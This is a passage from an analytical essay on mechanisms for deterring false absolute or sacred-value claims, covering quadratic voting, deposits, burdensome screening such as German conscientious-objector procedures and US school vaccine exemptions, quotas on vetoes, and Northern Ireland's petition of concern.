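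This deters a bluffer only if the other decisions matter to him. Victor, who cares only about the traffic noise, can spend all 100 credits on the road without giving up anything he wants. If the road is the only decision, everyone spends all their credits on it, the four supporters cast 40 votes against the objector's 10, and the result is the same as in a majority vote.

People can also cheat by splitting their budget. An account with 100 credits casts ten votes, but four accounts with 25 credits each cast five votes apiece, or 20 in total. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) gives the general rule for online organisations that vote with digital tokens, where splitting a holding across *n* accounts multiplies its votes by the square root of *n*. A county can check identities, but an objector could still ask relatives to spend their credits on the road.

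Bribery works in much the same way, because the first vote from each person is the cheapest. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) concludes that quadratic voting may help a briber, depending on how much members care about the outcome. If small holders are indifferent, their votes become more powerful without becoming more expensive to buy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes another danger. When voters all want the same outcome but some know more than others, rising prices can push the better-informed voters towards abstaining. An archaeologist who knew where the graves were might have too little personal interest in the road to spend credits on it.

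### What people do with a budget

In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues asked registered American voters about ten policies, such as raising the minimum wage and banning abortion. One group of 1,095 answered on a seven-point scale, another of 1,048 voted with 100 credits, and a third of 1,055 used the scale first and then the credits. Using the scale, 13.1 percent of the third group gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight policies. With credits, only 7.2 percent cast three or more votes on at least eight.

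The credits also led people to revise their answers more often, about five times on average compared with once on the scale. People who cast more votes for a policy were more likely to ask how to take action on it, although asking was free.

The budget would have forced even sincere people to give fewer extreme answers, so the drop doesn't show that the original answers were exaggerated. Some participants complained that they couldn't express how they truly felt. Others seem to have spent leftover credits on policies they had no opinion about, which adds noise to the results.

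The donations in Cavaillé and colleagues' survey were a better test because they involved money. About four months later, the researchers invited some of the same people to write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. The credit votes were again more strongly linked to how much people wrote than simple ratings were, though the smaller sample made this result less certain.

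The budget and the rising prices in quadratic voting both seem to matter. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) reports two experiments in which quadratic voting did better than a rating scale. When the researchers charged the same price for every vote, or kept the rising prices but removed the limit on spending, the advantage disappeared.

None of these surveys was used to make a decision. Casella (2019) came closer by using Californians' preferences on four proposed ballot measures to simulate thousands of elections. Quadratic voting produced more total benefit on average than majority voting or storable votes, a system in which people save votes for the issues they care about most. But it more often let a minority win when the majority had more to lose, which gives too much weight to strong claims.

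### Where groups have used it

Democratic lawmakers in Colorado used anonymous quadratic voting to decide which bills to give priority in the state budget. KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system* (2024) reports that a judge ordered them to stop in January 2024 because the public had a right to know how their representatives had voted. The Colorado Sun reports that they could continue if they published each member's votes. Publishing votes would bring back the reward for impressing supporters, which a secret vote removes.

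Audrey Tang has described Taiwan's use of quadratic voting to help choose the five winners of its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly competition for public projects. A pilot in Harlem, New York, used it to divide public money among local proposals. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* calls the pilot secure and practical, but RadicalxChange promotes the method. In *Mixture-of-Models*, a system published in January 2026, language models judge one another's answers using a budget of 100 and a square-root rule.

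Some groups have tried quadratic voting and then stopped using it. Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards useful projects after the fact, used it in its first funding round. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) records that the network then switched to averages and later to medians. The online forum LessWrong offered quadratic voting in its yearly review of the best posts, but in *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?* an organiser doubted that it was worth the extra complexity. Neither case tested whether quadratic voting discouraged false claims of a sacred value.

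### Naming a price and leaving a deposit

Under self-assessed valuation, an owner declares a price for a property, pays a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. Owners who declare too much pay more tax, while those who declare too little risk having to sell for less than the property is worth to them. Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, proposed a version in which the government could buy land at the owner's declared price.

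Suppose the tax is 10 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance each year that a buyer will accept the owner's honest price. Raising the price by $1 adds 10 cents to the tax and 10 cents to the average proceeds from a sale, so the owner gains nothing by overstating it. If the tax were only 2 percent, the owner would gain by overstating the price.

The method fails for an owner who would not sell at any price. If Miriam's family owned the burial ground, she would have to declare a figure high enough to keep every buyer away, and pay tax on it every year. Her figure would depend on how much tax she could afford, so it would be a poor measure of how much the graves meant to her. A road builder with enough money could still take the land.

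A group could ask for a deposit with every absolute claim and keep the money if an inquiry later found the claim false. Candidates in British parliamentary elections leave a similar deposit of £500, which they lose if they win less than 5 percent of the vote. This discourages people from standing for fun.

The deposit has to be larger if the inquiry is less accurate. Suppose the group drops the road whenever someone leaves a deposit, and doesn't reopen the decision after the inquiry. An ordinary objector who bluffs then avoids a loss of 4. If the inquiry catches 75 percent of bluffers, a deposit just above 5.3 is enough to deter them, because 75 percent of 5.3 is about 4. If it also wrongly rejects 25 percent of sincere claimants, they lose an average of 1.3 each. Bond and DePaulo found that unaided judges catch 47 percent of lies and reject 39 percent of true statements. With that accuracy,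 the deposit would have to exceed 8.5, and sincere claimants would lose an average of 3.3 each.

In another version, the group keeps the deposit only if the claimant later consents in return for money, so no one has to judge whether the claimant is sincere. An ordinary objector who held out for the full 7 would come out 3 ahead, so a deposit above 3 removes the profit. The rule should still let the claimant accept new graves or a different route, which a sincere person might want. It does not stop a bluffer who only wants the road gone.

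### When money makes people angrier

All these charges rely on people paying more when they care more. Someone with a sacred value may instead refuse to take part, because putting a figure on the graves seems like a betrayal of the dead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 sincere objectors and 50 tactical ones each face a charge of 7. Thirty of the sincere objectors refuse to put any figure on the graves, and the other 20 pay. Half of the tactical objectors would lose more than 7 from the road, so 25 of them pay. The charge lowers the sincere share from 50 percent of those who made the claim to 44 percent of those who pay. The main problem is that the group overrides 30 people with real convictions and may take their silence for indifference. The 25 tactical payers are less of a problem, because stopping a road that would harm them by more than 7 is good for the group as a whole.

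*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that money can offend in this way. The researchers surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed compromise on the issues studied. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise. These people, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

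Each person then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. These are two of the six sets of deals, all of which would create two states:

| | Israeli settlers | Palestinian students |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| Added material incentive | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years |
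| Added symbolic concession | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. This pattern appeared in every experiment with settlers and students, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way.

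The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, although they added no material benefit. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students by 48 percent, and the odds of intense support for violence among the settlers by 75 percent. Among the refugees, the concessions cut the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by 48 percent. People who read the concessions were no more confident that the deal would work, so they were apparently reacting to the gesture itself.

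The size of a payment can also matter. Atran and Axelrod describe asking the families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million the least acceptable. A small sum could replace lost wages or a demolished house, but a large one made it look as if the bomber had died for money.

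These results need some caution, partly because the deals were hypothetical. In some versions, the material incentive was a life of peace and prosperity rather than money. The offers also came from an enemy or a foreign power, and an offer from neighbours to pay for a new cemetery might cause less offence.

No independent team appears to have published a replication attempt of the experiments. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran and *What Sustains Wars* (2025) restate the conclusion, but both come from the same line of research. The Iranian survey by Dehghani, Atran and colleagues gave it only partial support, since the reaction appeared over nuclear energy but not over nuclear weapons. The finding is strong enough to make a group careful about offering money, but not to predict how a particular objector will react.

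It also concerns payment for giving something up, whereas under the Clarke tax people pay to keep it. The two may feel quite different. Religious communities raise money to buy and protect holy places, and nobody thinks they are selling them. A group that wanted to charge objectors could therefore present the charge as a contribution to protecting the graves, without asking objectors what price they would accept to give them up. Self-assessed valuation can't avoid that question, because it requires owners to state a price at which they must sell.

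The order of events may matter too. In 1951 Israel badly needed money but would not consider compensation from West Germany until its government had publicly acknowledged the suffering of the Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so that September, which allowed reparations talks to begin. Hamas and Israeli leaders told Atran and Axelrod that in their conflict, too, a symbolic concession was necessary before serious talks but could not replace practical terms.

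### Would credits cause less offence?

Vote credits may avoid some of the insult. They can't be exchanged for money, so an objector who uses them to protect the burial ground gives up influence rather than cash. People also find it easier to weigh one serious matter against another than against money, and most of the counterexamples in Baron and Leshner's interviews involved trades of that kind. But this is only a reasonable guess, because the surveys described above did not compare credits with money for people who held a value sacred. Having to use the same credits for the graves and for bus timetables could still seem disrespectful, and a separate budget for the most serious matters might help.

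Credits are also unfair to people with many sacred values. A community with five holy places under threat has 20 credits for each, enough for four votes, while Victor can cast ten votes on his one complaint about noise. A group could reduce this unfairness by giving more credits to people who face more threats, but then everyone would have a reason to invent threats.

The group must also decide how to treat an objector who refuses to bid. Counting a refusal as zero treats the most devoted people as though they didn't care. Economists who survey people about the value of forests call such answers protest zeros and often leave them out, which also removes the objectors from the total. Counting a refusal as an unlimited bid is no better, because every bluffer would then refuse.

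A fairer rule would charge the same for refusing to bid as for making the highest possible bid. If Miriam won't say how many votes she would put on the graves, the group could cast ten for her and treat her 100 credits as spent. She wouldn't have to name a figure, and a bluffer who copied her would lose his say on the other nine decisions. If the charge is in money, the group could let her give time and effort instead. If she refuses any exchange, the group should record her objection as unmeasured and look at other evidence, such as the years she has spent tending the graves.

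## Making absolute claims burdensome

An objector who won't put a price on the burial ground may still give up time to protect it. A group could require people who make absolute claims to do something burdensome, such as filling out a long form, attending a hearing or doing months of unpaid work, and accept the claim of anyone who does it.

### Screening by effort

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call such burdens "ordeals". They were writing about welfare payments, where officials often can't tell who needs help. If one applicant would gain 100 from a payment and another only 10, a requirement that each finds as burdensome as losing 11 keeps only the second applicant away.

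Suppose an exemption is worth 100 to a sincere claimant and 20 to a tactical one. If the burden of claiming it is below 20, both will claim, and if it is above 100, neither will. If it is between 20 and 100, only the sincere claimant will. But every sincere claimant has to bear the burden, so the group should set it just above 20.

Even that may do more harm than good. Suppose each exemption leaves the rest of the community 50 worse off. A sincere claim then makes the community as a whole 50 better off, while a tactical one makes it 30 worse off. If there are 100 sincere claimants, a burden of 21 on each adds up to a loss of 2,100. Deterring a bluffer prevents a loss of 30, so the burden is worthwhile only if there would otherwise be more than 70 bluffers. A community with ten bluffers would do better to tolerate them.

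A fee of 21 would separate the two kinds of claimant as well as a queue does, and somebody would receive the money, whereas nobody benefits from the hours spent waiting. The best burdens therefore do some good, or weigh more heavily on bluffers than on sincere people. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of an insurer that pays for treatment only in hospital. Most seriously ill people would want to be in hospital anyway, while someone exaggerating an illness would not. Such a rule can still hurt sincere people. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a girl with encephalitis who wanted to be at home but could get public insurance only in hospital, until President Reagan had the requirement waived.

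The group could ask each objector to spend ten Saturdays a year looking after the graves at the burial ground. Miriam already does this, so it would add almost no burden for her, but Victor would find it tedious.

### When the burden falls on the wrong people

This arithmetic assumes a burden is equally heavy for everyone, which is rarely true of paperwork. Suppose objectors have to fill in a twelve-page form and attend a weekday hearing.

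| Objector | Value of the exemption | Cost of the form and hearing | Makes the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, with an office job | 100 | 21 | Yes |
| Sincere, works shifts and reads slowly | 100 | 110 | No |
| Tactical, with an office job | 20 | 21 | No |
| Tactical, with a lawyer in the family | 20 | 5 | Yes |

The screen now excludes one of the two sincere objectors and lets through one of the two bluffers. Doubling the paperwork would not change any of the four decisions, but it would double the burden on the remaining sincere objector. The shift worker's absence is also weak evidence of how much she cares. If she would lose her job for missing a shift, she might stay away even if the graves meant a great deal to her.

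There is some evidence that harsher burdens can be useless in practice. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, which describes a field experiment with cash aid in Indonesia, reports that burdens can affect who chooses to apply, but that a somewhat heavier burden may only make applying harder. It estimates that waiting times would have to rise dramatically, for example by tripling to nine hours or more, to detectably improve who applied.

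### Conscientious objection in Germany

Germany has tried both judging objectors and burdening them. Its 1949 constitution protects people whose conscience forbids them to fight. When West Germany introduced conscription in 1956, it limited this protection, much as American law did, to men who rejected all use of weapons. These men had to prove their case at a hearing.

According to the historian Patrick Bernhard's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung per Postkarte*, a lawyer from the defence ministry led the questioning in these examinations of conscience, and three lay members voted on the result. The examiners soon relied on stock questions, such as whether the applicant would shoot down a bomber pilot who was about to kill 5,000 people. Objectors' associations circulated stock answers, which made the questions useless.

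About three-quarters of the applicants whose cases were settled between 1957 and 1974 won recognition, many of them only on appeal. But officials rejected some men who then refused to carry weapons in the army, and some of them went to jail. Bernhard records that two soldiers killed themselves after officials rejected their claims, and that another 30 tried to. The governing parties acknowledged in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wehrpflichtgesetzes und des Zivildienstgesetzes* (1977) that the procedure favoured articulate applicants and had led to wrong decisions.

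In August 1977, West Germany abolished the examination of conscience for most conscripts. They could now choose civilian service by sending a declaration short enough to fit on a postcard. The constitutional court suspended the law that December and struck it down in April 1978. It held that the constitution excuses only people with reasons of conscience, so parliament could not let men choose freely between the army and civilian work. Under the ruling, parliament could still avoid hearings by making civilian service demanding enough that a man's willingness to do it would be evidence of his conviction.

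A new government took this course. From 1984, men who had not yet served and had not been called up could apply for objector status in writing, with a CV, a personal statement of their reasons and a police certificate. In return, civilian service rose from 16 months to 20, while military service stayed at 15. The federal government called the longer service the main test of whether objectors were serious (Bundesregierung, 1985). It also stopped approving new civilian posts in offices, such as porter and telephone operator, because they were too easy. Officials turned away applicants who would not have to serve anyway, since they could not take the test.

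The constitutional court accepted the 20 months of civilian service in 1985. The constitution forbids civilian service to last longer than military service, but the court counted the reserve exercises that soldiers could also be required to do, which brought their legal maximum to 24 months. Two judges disagreed with this reading, though they accepted that longer service could be evidence of conviction.

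The new procedure almost eliminated judgments about sincerity. By June 1985, the civilian service office had recognised 41,483 men, rejected only 90 because their reasons did not qualify, and sent 16 to a hearing because it doubted them. In 1983, the old committees had recognised only about half of the men whose cases they decided.

| What changed | Applications before | Applications after |
|---|---|---|
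| A declaration replaced the examination in August 1977 | About 41,000 in 1976 | 69,969 in 1977 |
| The examination returned | 69,969 in 1977 | 39,698 in 1978 |
| Longer service replaced most hearings in 1984 | 59,776 in 1982 and 68,334 in 1983 | 43,875 in 1984 |
| Service became shorter in late 1990 (western states only) | About 74,000 in 1990 | About 132,000 in 1991 |
| Registration of young men began in January 2026 | 3,879 in 2025 | 16,869 from January to October 2026 |

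Applications appear to rise when claims become easier and fall when they become harder, but the size of each change is misleading. Some men who sent a postcard in 1977 would otherwise have applied in 1978, which raised the 1977 figure and lowered the 1978 figure. Some were probably sincere objectors who had been afraid of the examination.

The same thing happened before the 1984 reform. Men who applied by the end of June 1983 needed to serve only 16 months, so objectors' groups urged men to apply before the deadline, and some parents applied on behalf of their babies. Applications in 1984 were 36 percent lower than in 1983 but only 27 percent lower than in 1982. In the first half of 1985, they were 14 percent lower than in the first half of 1982.

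The reform also sped up decisions, which made applying less useful as a way to delay service. Before the reform, about 101,000 cases were waiting for a decision, and the German government believed that some men applied only to put off their service until after university, hoping never to serve. Faster decisions may have discouraged those men as much as the extra four months did.

The jump in applications in 1991 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a burden. Germany had just cut civilian service to 15 months and military service to 12, so objectors served three extra months instead of five, but the Gulf War also began that January. The Bundesregierung's *Entwicklung der Kriegsdienstverweigerungszahlen* (1994) lists applications by year of birth. Among men born in 1960 or earlier, applications rose from about 1,600 to about 8,000. Most of these men were too old for basic service,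 so its length can hardly have mattered to them, and the war is a more likely explanation. Among younger men, the two causes can't be separated using these figures.

Germany made the two kinds of service equally long in 2004 and suspended conscription in 2011. Applications fell to 126 in 2019, according to Deutscher Bundestag figures, then began to rise after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

A new military service law took effect on 1 January 2026. Men born from 2008 onwards must answer a questionnaire about their willingness to serve, and from 2027 they must all attend a medical examination (Becker, Akbulut and colleagues, 2026, *Umsetzung des Wehrdienst-Modernisierungsgesetzes im zweiten Quartal 2026*). Nobody has to join the army yet. The adviser Tobiassen (2026) notes that parliament would have to pass another law before compulsory service could resume.

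Even so, taz's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026) reports 16,869 conscientious objector applications in the first ten months of 2026. Some may date from 2025, because applications go to the armed forces before they reach the office that decides them. The armed forces received 7,691 in 2025 according to the Bundesregierung (2026), about twice as many as reached that office.

*Steiler Anstieg bei Zahl der Kriegsdienstverweigerer* (2026) explains that applicants now have no civilian service to perform and need only a short letter, a CV and a detailed personal statement. They must also have a medical examination, and the Deutscher Bundestag (2026) rejected a petition to drop that requirement. These steps were much the same in 2025, so an easier procedure can't explain the increase. Experts cited by taz attribute the increase mainly to the threat from Russia. The questionnaire probably also led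 many young men to consider the matter for the first time. Some applicants may want protection against a future draft without having a conscientious objection, but the totals can't show how many.

### School vaccines in the United States

American states require children to be vaccinated before they start school, but most excuse families who object on religious or personal grounds. The procedures range from signing a form to writing a letter and having it notarised. Where the procedure is easy, indifferent parents use it as well as sincere and tactical objectors, because signing a form can take less time than visiting a doctor or finding a child's records.

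In 2006, Saad Omer and colleagues compared states with easy exemption procedures to states with harder ones. The average rate of non-medical exemptions rose from 1.26 percent in 1991 to 2.51 percent in 2004 in the states with easy procedures, but did not change significantly in the others. Whooping cough was also about 50 percent more common in the states with easy procedures. But these states may have had more sceptical parents to begin with, which would give their legislators a reason to keep exemptions easy.

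Washington State offers a better test because it changed its procedure. Until 2011, a parent could exempt a child from required vaccines by signing a form. The state then required a health professional to sign a statement that they had discussed the benefits and risks of vaccination with the parent, unless the parent belonged to a church that rejects medical treatment. Omer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the exemption rate fell by about 40 percent, or 2.9 percentage points.

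Vaccination rates rose for most of the required vaccines, which suggests that many parents who stopped claiming exemptions had their children vaccinated. The appointment may have deterred parents who had claimed exemptions only to avoid the trouble of vaccinating, but it also gave doctors a chance to change parents' minds. Washington's 2012 whooping cough epidemic, with nearly 5,000 cases, may also have frightened some parents into vaccinating.

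California went further and stopped granting non-medical exemptions in 2016. The share of kindergartners with a personal-belief exemption fell from 2.4 percent to 0.6 percent in a year, though some children kept exemptions they already had. Paul Delamater and colleagues found that medical exemptions tripled over the same period, from 0.17 to 0.51 percent, and rose most in counties where personal-belief exemptions had been common. By 2018–19 the medical rate was about 0.9 percent, an increase equal to roughly 30 percent of the personal-belief exemptions held just before the ban.

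Some parents had clearly found doctors willing to help them. But the new law also gave doctors more freedom to decide what counted as a medical reason, and allowed them to consider a family's medical history. Some children with real medical problems may also have previously used the personal-belief form because it was easier to get. California responded in 2019 with a law that lets the state review exemptions from doctors who write five or more in a year.

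The overall share of California kindergartners without all their required vaccines fell from 9.8 percent in 2013 to 4.9 percent in 2017. The ban accounts for only part of the drop, because the state had also required counselling from 2014 and told schools to admit fewer children on the promise that they would catch up later.

A similar shift could happen in a group that makes it burdensome to claim the burial ground is sacred. Victor might drop that claim and say instead that a rare newt lives there.

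The CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) puts the national exemption rate at 4.2 percent for 2025–26, or about 155,000 children, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier. The rate rose in 41 states and the District of Columbia. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) attributes the increase since 2019–20 entirely to non-medical exemptions. A rise in so many states in one year probably reflects a change in parents' attitudes more than in paperwork.

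Stricter states still tend to have higher vaccination rates. Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that measles vaccination coverage ranged from 75.2 percent in Idaho, which allows exemptions for personal beliefs, to 98.9 percent in West Virginia, which has long been one of the strictest states.

### What a fall in claims shows

A burden can remove tactical claimants, people who never cared much either way, or sincere people who gave up. The total doesn't reveal which. Suppose 100 residents make absolute claims about the burial ground, and only 60 do so after the group introduces a burden, the same proportional drop as in Washington. Here are two ways in which that could happen:

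| | Before | After, if only indifferent people leave | After, if sincere people leave too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Tactical | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Indifferent | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Share who are sincere | 40% | 67% | 33% |

Neither version deters any bluffers. The remaining claims are much more believable than before in one version and less believable in the other.

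Asking people why they made a claim can help show whom a harder procedure would affect. *Parental attitudes and perceptions associated with childhood vaccine exemptions in high-exemption schools* reports a survey in Arizona in which parents who had claimed exemptions seemed to have done so because of their beliefs and not for convenience. If that is right, a harder procedure at those schools would mainly burden people with real objections. But few parents answered, and those who cared most may have been the most likely to reply.

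The group could also look at who drops out. If many residents with long records of tending the graves stop making claims, the burden is probably too heavy. The group could contact a random sample of those who stopped, offer to help them with the form, and see how many then complete it. What people do afterwards can also indicate how strong their objection was. A parent who has the child vaccinated after an hour's counselling probably had a weaker objection than one who starts teaching the child at home instead.

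### Do burdens punish conscience?

Many people object to this kind of screening because it burdens sincere people for other people's dishonesty. A bluffer who finds 20 months of civilian service too long can do 15 months in the army and lose only the advantage he was trying to gain, but a sincere objector has to serve the extra five months to exercise a right the constitution already gives him. Humanistische Union's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung kein Grundrecht wie jedes andere auch* argues that the core of this right can't be weighed against the needs of defence, even in wartime. On that view, a state also shouldn't require people to serve longer for exercising it.

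The UN Human Rights Committee partly accepted this objection in *Foin v. France* (1999). France required objectors to serve for 24 months, twice as long as soldiers, and defended the difference as a test of sincerity. The committee found this discriminatory. It said the nature of the work or the training it required could justify a longer service, but France had offered no such reason. Nine years earlier, in *Järvinen v. Finland*, the committee had accepted 16 months of service for objectors and 8 for soldiers, partly because Finland had stopped examining objectors' convictions.

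The best reply is that hearings burden conscience too. German applicants had to defend their deepest beliefs before strangers, and some went to jail because they were wrongly disbelieved. Many would surely have preferred to serve five more months instead. Some of the extra time also only matched what soldiers had to do, since they lived in barracks and could be recalled for exercises. A burden that makes an objector's position about as demanding as everyone else's removes much of the reward for bluffing without punishing anyone. This reply is much weaker when the burden is pointless or far heavier than the duty it replaces.

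A group might let objectors choose between a hearing and some required work, so that a shy person could choose the work and someone with no free time could choose the hearing. Bluffers would choose whichever was easier for them, so both options would have to be reasonably effective at deterring false claims.

Some people will refuse the burden for the same reason they make the claim. In 1993, according to the German government, 22 recognised conscientious objectors also refused civilian service for non-religious reasons, and officials filed criminal complaints against them. Under a system that treats willingness to serve as proof of sincerity, these men failed, even though risking a criminal conviction is at least as good evidence of sincerity.

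## Limiting the number and scope of absolute claims

A group can also let people make absolute claims without any burden, but limit how many each person may make or which subjects the claims may cover.

### Two vital issues in ten

Suppose the five representatives face ten decisions this year, and a proposal falls if anyone calls the issue vital. The fifth representative would lose 9 from one proposal, 8 from another, 4 from the road and 1 from each of the other seven. Without a limit, the fifth representative calls all ten vital and avoids a total loss of 28. If each person may make only two such claims, the fifth does best to block the two proposals with the largest losses, which avoids a loss of 17. The fifth therefore lets the road go ahead, without anyone having to judge whether a claim is sincere.

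Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general result of this kind. In their scheme, people report how they feel about every issue, but they must give each possible report as often as it would be true in the long run. Someone who finds a fifth of all issues vital must call exactly two in ten vital. The group then decides each issue as if the reports were true. Someone who calls a minor issue vital and a vital one minor mostly wins the issue they care less about. As the number of decisions grows, the share of false reports shrinks towards zero, and people do about as well as they would if everyone were honest. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a detail of the proof, but the result still holds.

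Some reports have to be false because vital issues don't arise at an even rate. If each issue has a one in five chance of being vital to a person, about 32 percent of people will have more than two vital issues in ten, and about 38 percent will have fewer than two.

| Decisions | Vital claims per person | Average share of truly vital issues left without a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 24% |
| 100 | 20 | 8% |
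| 1,000 | 200 | 2.5% |

A parliament may take hundreds of decisions in a term, but a village rarely does.

The allowance shows what a person cares about most, but not whether they care more than others do. Like vote credits, it doesn't deter Victor, who cares only about the road.

Timing also matters, because a claim used now can't be used later. Suppose the fifth has one claim left, and each later decision has a one in five chance of causing them a loss of 20 and otherwise causes none. If three decisions remain after the road, keeping the claim is worth about 9.8 on average, so the fifth won't use it to avoid a loss of 4. If only one remains, keeping it is worth 4, the same as using it. At the last decision of the year, the claim is about to expire, so the fifth may use it on anything. Claims made at the end of a term are therefore the least informative, unless people can carry unused ones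 forward.

### More sacred matters than the quota allows

Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that a person's feelings about one issue are independent of their feelings about the next, and that the group knows how often each person finds an issue vital. Both assumptions can fail for sacred values. If all ten proposals are for roads through the same valley, a family with graves there may find all of them vital, while people elsewhere find none vital.

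In principle, a community with five holy places at risk should get five claims, because the allowance is supposed to match how often each person has a genuine claim. But giving more claims to people who face more threats would encourage people to invent threats, just as giving them extra credits would.

Jackson and Sonnenschein describe the same problem with a seller who has 500 objects and values every one highly. The scheme forces her to report low values for 300 of them, so she can expect to lose by taking part. Their remedy lets any participant leave after seeing the results, in which case none of the 500 objects is sold. Participants can't drop out of single sales, because some would then lie and escape the sales that went badly. People would seldom want to leave when there are many independent decisions, but with only ten, a community with five holy places might well do so. It would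 then block all ten proposals, whereas an ordinary veto would have blocked five.

### Blocking in consensus groups

Housing cooperatives, activist groups and some religious bodies decide by consensus, which usually means that one member can block a proposal. Many restrict this power. *On Conflict and Consensus*, a 1987 handbook by C. T. Butler and Amy Rothstein, says that an objection can block a proposal only if the group accepts that it rests on shared principles and not on personal preference. This rule would stop Victor from blocking the road over noise. It might also stop Miriam, if the group's founding principles concern affordable housing and its members didn't think to include respect for the dead.

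Formal quotas on blocks seem to be rare, but Caroline Estes, who taught consensus methods for decades, informally advised people to block only a handful of times in their lives. This relies on members' restraint, so it does little to stop a determined bluffer.

N Street Cohousing, a community in Davis, California, requires members who block a proposal to help find an alternative. They have to meet the proposal's supporters up to six times over about three months. If they can't agree on a new plan, the original one returns and can pass with 75 percent of the vote. A bluffer has to give up several evenings and may only delay the plan. A sincere member who believes no alternative could be acceptable has to attend the same meetings and can still lose the vote.

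Diana Leafe Christian, who writes about such communities, reports that N Street has seldom needed the later steps. The rule may discourage weak objections, or neighbours who chose to live together may simply rarely reach deadlock. Most of the evidence on these rules comes from handbooks, trainers and members' recollections. No study appears to have compared similar groups with and without such rules, and a county can't assume its residents will behave like people who chose one another as neighbours.

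### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The Northern Ireland Assembly is a much larger test. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence, gave members a way to protect their community's vital interests. If 30 members sign a petition of concern about a proposal, it needs cross-community support to pass. That requires either a majority of unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and a majority of nationalists, who want a united Ireland, or 60 percent of all members voting, including 40 percent of each group.

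Under the Agreement, a petition was also supposed to send the measure to a special committee, which would check whether it met human rights and equality requirements. CAJ, a Belfast human rights organisation, records in its *Written Evidence to the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee* (2023) that no petition had ever led the Assembly to convene the special committee, so in practice members needed only 30 signatures.

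The early figures below come from the Northern Ireland Assembly's *additional info on petitions of concern*, and the 2011 to 2016 figures come from The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*.

| Period | Petitions | Could one party supply 30 signatures? |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to October 2002 | 7 | No |
| May 2007 to early 2011 | 33 | Yes |
| 2011 to 2016 | 115 | Yes |
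| 2020 to 2022 | 1, which fell one signature short | No |
| 2026, up to November | At least 3, all successful | No |

Only the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) could act alone. Its members signed 86 of the 115 petitions and supplied every signature on 82 of them. The total overstates how many subjects were in dispute, because the petitions concerned only 31 bills and motions, and the DUP opposed 47 amendments to a single welfare bill. The Detail also found that members had used petitions to shield three of the five colleagues who had broken the code of conduct since late 2012, which had little to do with protecting a community.

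In November 2015, the DUP blocked same-sex marriage after members voted for it by 53 to 52. Many objectors were probably sincere, but a sincere religious conviction is not the same as a vital interest of the unionist community.

These figures suggest that a veto meant for vital interests becomes a general veto when nobody checks whether such an interest is at stake. They provide little evidence of how often politicians lie about sacred values, since nobody had to claim one in order to sign. The veto didn't stop lawmaking, however. Alex Schwartz, a law lecturer in Belfast, pointed out that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto.

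### A waiting period and a second party

The parties agreed to reform the petition of concern in 2020, and the *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* put much of the agreement into law. The 30 signatories must now include members of at least two parties, or independents, and 30 members must confirm the petition after 14 days. Members can no longer use it against penalties for misconduct or to stop a bill at its first main vote. According to the UK Government's *First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism*, the parties also agreed that each petition would include reasons and that nobody would use one against a motion with no legal effect.

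Petitions became rare after 2016, but the reform probably explains little of the decline. The DUP fell below 30 seats in 2017, and the Assembly then spent about five of the next seven years suspended or unable to function. CAJ also suggests that another veto may have displaced petitions. Under a separate rule, three ministers can demand a cross-community vote within the government. Ministers used this power six times in 2020, as often as in 2011 to 2016 combined, and CAJ understands that DUP ministers did so every time. The pandemic is another possible cause, since two of the six votes were about COVID-19 restrictions and three were about early medical abortion during the emergency.

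In January 2026, unionist parties used a petition to defeat a motion seeking observer status for Northern Ireland in the European Parliament. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* calls it the first successful petition since November 2015. The DUP said the motion would edge Northern Ireland away from the United Kingdom, which is the kind of interest the veto was meant to protect. But the motion was non-binding, and the parties had agreed not to use petitions on non-binding motions. The Assembly had never adopted the rules needed to enforce that agreement.

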